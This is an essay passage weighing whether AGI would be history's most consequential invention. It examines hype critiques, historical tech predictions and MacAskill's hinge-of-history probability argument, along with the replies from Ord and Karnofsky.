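
The example also shows when slowing down would be worthwhile. Suppose a two-year delay cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The expected value would rise by 55 units. If the benefits of success came evenly over 50 years, and the delay simply meant that people missed two of those years, they would lose at most 4 units. If the delay cut the risk only to 9.9%, the expected value would rise by about 1 unit, too little to justify the wait.

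Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved very little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

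## Is the claim hype?

Amodei, Altman and Pichai all run companies that sell AI, and Wang helps to run one. It is reasonable to suspect hype when the people who rank a technology highest also profit from it, but it is harder to say how much that suspicion proves.

### Who profits

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that AGI is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other way of solving a problem. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, in 2025 dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build more data centres and let AGI solve it.

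Schmidt's conclusion wouldn't follow even if Losey were right. AGI could be the greatest invention in history and still arrive too late to prevent much of the warming. The institute adds that dealing with climate change takes political will, cooperation between countries and help for people who have lost their homes, and that talk of a technical fix hides these needs. The institute is mainly objecting to how people use the claim, which isn't evidence that the claim is false.

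The institute also thinks the promise of AGI protects the industry. AI companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and investors are more willing to pay if AGI always seems close. The spending strengthens the few companies that already control the data and the computing power. The race to AGI also seems hard to stop, which gives governments an excuse to do little about the effects AI already has.

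Money has even affected the definition of AGI. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about that much in 2024 alone, so meeting this definition would not by itself make AGI the most consequential invention in history.

None of this shows the claim is false. Drug companies profit from saying their vaccines work, and the vaccines mostly do. If a company would praise its product whether or not it was any good, the praise is almost no evidence for or against the product.

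A better reason for doubt is that AGI's promoters can dismiss almost any evidence against their claims. The institute argues that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how they would work. AGI is by definition free of the faults of today's models, so those faults never count against it. This is a fair complaint about Losey, who says that AGI will solve problems in every field without explaining how. It is less fair to Good, or to the economists who model explosive growth, because they set out steps that critics such as Frey can challenge one at a time.

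Some of the institute's other evidence is weaker. It cites scholars who hold that large models create nothing and only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. That is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof, at least in mathematics. The institute also cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They may be right, but the survey is about how soon AGI will come and by what route, which has little bearing on how much it would matter.

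### Is "AI" even one thing?

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con that lets a few companies get rich from other people's creative work, data and labour while replacing good services with poor imitations. They say "AI" is a marketing term that doesn't name any single technology. Companies use it for software that helps to set bail, sorts photographs, recommends films, transcribes speech or generates text, but not for calculators, even though calculators are far better than people at arithmetic. Using one name for so many products makes each of them seem cleverer, because people who are impressed by a fluent chatbot may also trust a program that decides who gets a loan.

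This is a good objection to Pichai's comparison with electricity and fire, which ranks "AI" as though it were one invention. The objection matters less for Losey's claim, which is about one kind of machine with a stated ability.

Bender and Hanna (2025) raise a separate objection to AGI in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their book. They argue that general intelligence has no accepted definition, that nobody can measure it, and that people have used the idea for more than a century to justify racism and inequality. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a Microsoft team claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that argued that racial groups differ in inborn intelligence. The team removed the definition after Bender and Hanna told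 them where it came from.

The story shows how little thought some researchers had given to the word. But a definition of AGI doesn't have to treat intelligence as a single measurable quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is based on whether a system can outperform professionals at their jobs, and at what cost, so even someone who rejects all IQ tests can use it.

### The ideas behind AGI

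The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the motive to ideas as well as money. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and beliefs, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their argument that the values behind much of the drive for AGI come from the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. They think the same prejudices remain common among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead, because they can write safety rules for those.

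An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered correlation and regression, which economists rely on. Gebru and Torres's history is more relevant to whether AGI would be good for people, since builders who don't care about some groups may build machines that harm those groups.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see what opponents in Silicon Valley have in common. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in human history, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AGI to wipe out humanity if people build it with their present understanding. Yet both assume that the human mind isn't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI is among the most important technologies that will shape it.

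A reader should be less impressed that hopeful and fearful people agree AGI would be enormously important, because many of them have read the same books and argued on the same websites for years. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached that view separately.

Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held all seven. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle the galaxy. Brennan also argues that the dispute is really about facts, because anyone who thought AI might cause human extinction within 30 years would worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is too strong, because how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whether future generations count, as the worked example of a catastrophe showed. But Brennan is right that philosophy can't settle whether a machine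 could cause the catastrophe.

Torres also takes technology seriously, writing in a passage Brennan quotes that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. Someone can believe AGI could have terrible consequences and still reject the whole outlook of the people building it.

### Warnings that advertise

In 2026 some of the AI industry's own employees and executives, including Amodei, called for slower development, which would be odd if the claim were only a sales pitch.

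Critics reply that warnings about AI can also advertise it. Bender and Hanna say that talk of killer machines makes the people who build them look powerful, "if not godlike", and distracts from present harms. One such harm they cite is the arrest of Robert Williams by Detroit police in 2020, in front of his daughters, because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a thief. The AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement included a warning that human-level AI might damage society, as well as benefit it, to a degree that was hard to imagine. The institute adds that fear of such AI encourages the United States to race against China.

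This has some merit. Asking the whole industry to slow down also hurts a leading company much less than slowing down on its own would, and it may hold back rivals that are catching up. A company gives better evidence that it means what it says when it delays a product it could have sold.

But even a costly delay would show only that the company was sincere, not that it was right. Good had no machine to sell when he wrote about the last invention, yet his guess of 1978 was badly wrong. A self-interested warning can also be accurate. Albert Einstein was raising money for a committee of atomic scientists in January 1947 when he wrote that atomic energy was the most revolutionary force since prehistoric people discovered fire, but the bomb was still dangerous.

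An AI executive's beliefs about AGI, whether hopeful or frightened, therefore deserve very little weight. A company's figures about itself, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, also deserve some skepticism. Independent programs checked the Riemann proof, so it does not need the same skepticism. Critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna, for example, have a book and a podcast to promote, but that is not a reason to dismiss their arguments, just as having shareholders is not a reason to dismiss Altman's.

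### The biggest thing since fire

Others after Einstein also compared new technologies to fire. In a discussion of the internet published by Harper's Magazine in August 1995, John Perry Barlow called the spread of networked computers "the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire". Barlow, who helped found the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said he used to think the internet was just the biggest thing since Gutenberg, but now had to go back further. Pichai later compared AI to fire.

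When most people had never used the internet, Barlow saw how much it would matter, but he was probably wrong to rank it above every invention since fire. That would place it above farming, writing and the steam engine, and few historians would agree. Silver puts the internet one level below fire on his scale.

Predictions about atomic energy have a mixed record. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, but it never became that cheap. Nuclear weapons, however, are arguably among the most important inventions ever, so Einstein's statement has held up much better than Strauss's.

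The telegraph disappointed people in a different way. It changed trade and news a great deal, but it didn't bring the peace that some had predicted. When engineers completed the first cable across the Atlantic in 1858, two New York journalists, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, wrote that old hostilities could not survive now that nations had such a way to exchange thoughts. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later. From 1866 onwards, working cables let London merchants learn New York prices within a day or so instead of waiting about ten days for a ship.

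Some grand claims about inventions have proved right. Panero (2013), in *The culture of the copy*, quotes the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the compass had influenced human affairs more than any empire or religious sect. Two centuries later, the novelist Victor Hugo called printing the greatest event in history. Both men were writing with hindsight. Panero also quotes the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who thought that people in the sixteenth century had no idea what printing was doing to them. If he was right, people may struggle to rank an invention during its own century.

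The closest parallel to Losey's claim is one the chemist William Crookes made in 1898. He warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air, and he called this one of the great discoveries awaiting them. Like Losey, he described the importance of something nobody could yet make on a useful scale. Haber's method followed 11 years later and proved him right. However, Crookes knew exactly what the invention would do and why people needed it, and nobody knows that about AGI.

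### What such a list leaves out

Sceptics have made failed predictions too, so counting only the enthusiasts' failures gives the false impression that enthusiasts are always wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from atoms was talking moonshine, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

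A list of famous technologies has the opposite fault, because it leaves out inventions that people have forgotten. In 2001 the investor John Doerr reportedly speculated that the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter then still secret, would be more important than the internet. There must have been many similar claims about devices that are now more obscure. Nobody seems to have counted how often people overrate new technologies and how often they underrate them, so these cases can't reliably show how often such predictions are wrong.

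AI's own record of hype is also less clear than its critics suggest. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky relies on an Open Philanthropy review, which found that AI hype probably peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs for commercial use. Karnofsky therefore rejects the idea that technologists have constantly said human-level AI was imminent.

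In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would get there first. The programme failed by its own standards. The AI Now Institute draws a lesson for today because the programme, like current AI development, depended on more computing power and data rather than on a scientific breakthrough. This is a good reason to be careful with public money. But the programme never produced artificial general intelligence, so its failure can't show how important that invention would be.

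Most of these mistakes were about what a technology would do or when it would arrive. The telegraph and atomic energy brought neither lasting peace nor free electricity, but both mattered a great deal. This record is a reason to be more sceptical of the dates and particular benefits that promoters of AGI promise, such as Losey's fair distribution of resources, than of the broad claim that AGI would be very important. Neither the internet nor atomic energy has clearly outranked every invention since fire, but two cases are too few to settle much about AGI's rank, and neither technology could invent anything.

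### MacAskill's arithmetic

A sincere and well-informed person might still be wrong to think they live at a turning point, because any given period is unlikely to be one. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues against this.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had tried out the argument the year before in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). He imagines someone who wants to improve the very long-run future and can give resources to like-minded people living at any time, provided they spend them directly instead of investing them. He defines the most influential time as the time when this person would most want the resources spent.

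MacAskill supposes a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which he takes as a rough upper limit. That gives an expected future of at least 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 1,000,000. Early centuries may be more likely, but even if only the first tenth counted, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. He later corrected how he had stated the argument. The chance is 1 in *n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, so it is tiny only if the future is very long.

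MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is "fishy", because there is an obvious alternative explanation for it, which is that we have reasoned badly. A pack of cards dealt in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, is suspicious in the same way. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but an observer who sees it should suspect that nobody shuffled the cards. Bad reasoning could explain the belief because people notice what is happening around them more than the past or the future, and they look for arguments that support their own cause.

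MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. Statisticians measure this with a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. A factor of 100 is very strong, but raising a chance of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of more than 10,000. MacAskill suggests that about one of the past hundred centuries would have wrongly seemed pivotal to people living in it, a figure he thinks is generous to the view that our century is pivotal. The birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the start of the industrial revolution are his examples of times that might have seemed pivotal. If one century in a hundred is a false alarm, the factor is at most 100, and the chance rises only to about 1 in 1,000. After considering further arguments, he put his own estimate between 0.1% and 1%, and called it very unstable.

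### Ord's and Karnofsky's replies

Toby Ord replied under the post that its conclusion depends mostly on the starting figure, and that MacAskill had chosen that figure badly. If humanity dies out, or if somebody permanently fixes its values, that can't happen again in a later century. Early centuries should therefore get more of the probability than late ones.

Ord prefers a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something could have happened in each of *n* equal periods but hasn't, the rule gives it a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next one. Ord takes *Homo sapiens* to be 2,000 centuries old, so the chance of a pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000. But he thinks it makes more sense to count lives than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A slightly different version of the rule gives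 1 in 40.

MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under the rule, the first person ever born would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if billions more were on the way. The answer also depends on when the counting starts. Someone who started with the first mammals would get a much lower figure than someone who started with the first computers. The rule's probabilities also don't sum to 1. If only three people were ever going to live, it would give a total chance of 3/4 that one of them was the most influential, although one of them must be.

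Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method implies human extinction this century is almost impossible, merely because it assumes a long future, before anyone has looked at the evidence on weapons or viruses. Ord's argument seems stronger than MacAskill's where an event really does rule out later ones. His figure of 1 in 20 is still shaky, because it depends so much on what one counts.

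Karnofsky accepts more of MacAskill's argument, but he thinks this is plainly not an average century. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, people alive today are among the very first. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it could not keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Karnofsky finds it reasonable to think that humanity might start a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each one about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering most for that civilisation. His own estimate is a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century. He admits that 1 in 1,000 is still about a hundred times too low to justify that estimate, so the rest of the support has to come from evidence about AI.

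The table applies the same evidence, with a Bayes factor of 100, to each starting point.

| Starting point | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, every century equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, only the first tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Karnofsky | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Ord, counting lifetimes | 1 in 20 | 84% |

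People who agree about the evidence could end up anywhere from near-certain disbelief to fairly confident belief. The last row is probably too high. Ord's figure is for a pivotal event of some kind, which might not make this the most influential time. The figure also already accounts for the unusually large number of people alive today, so using that fact again as evidence would count it twice.

### An influential time and a great invention

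Losey's claim is about an invention, while MacAskill's argument is about how much good a person can do at a particular time. MacAskill says that the twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but that one person might have had more influence in the seventeenth because far fewer people were alive. AGI could be the most consequential invention in history even if nobody could change how it turned out, in which case this would not be an especially influential time. A time can also be influential without any great invention. One of MacAskill's examples is the period when Americans wrote their constitution.

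The two claims also involve different comparisons. MacAskill compares this century with perhaps a million that haven't happened yet. Losey compares AGI only with existing inventions, and Altman's remark about melted sand covers only history "so far", so a greater invention in the year 5000 would not prove either of them wrong.

The starting probability for Losey's claim should therefore be much higher. If 100 past inventions were serious candidates for the greatest and nothing distinguished AGI from them, AGI would have a 1 in 101 chance of coming first. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that to even odds. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but any sensible list of great inventions would have far fewer than a million entries. AGI also differs from a random entry because, by definition, it could do nearly all intellectual work. MacAskill's warning about bias still applies, since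 people easily overrate the technology of their own time, but the claim's initial improbability is only a modest obstacle.

Doubt that we live at the most influential time ever is a much larger obstacle to one dramatic version of the claim than to Losey's. On the view that MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, and whoever or whatever controls the superintelligence determines the whole future of civilisation. If that happened this century, and people could affect the outcome, this would be the most influential time ever. MacAskill points out that anyone who finds that too unlikely to believe must also reject the view of AGI that implies it. They could still agree with Losey, because AGI could be more consequential than the wheel and the printing press without determining the whole future of civilisation.
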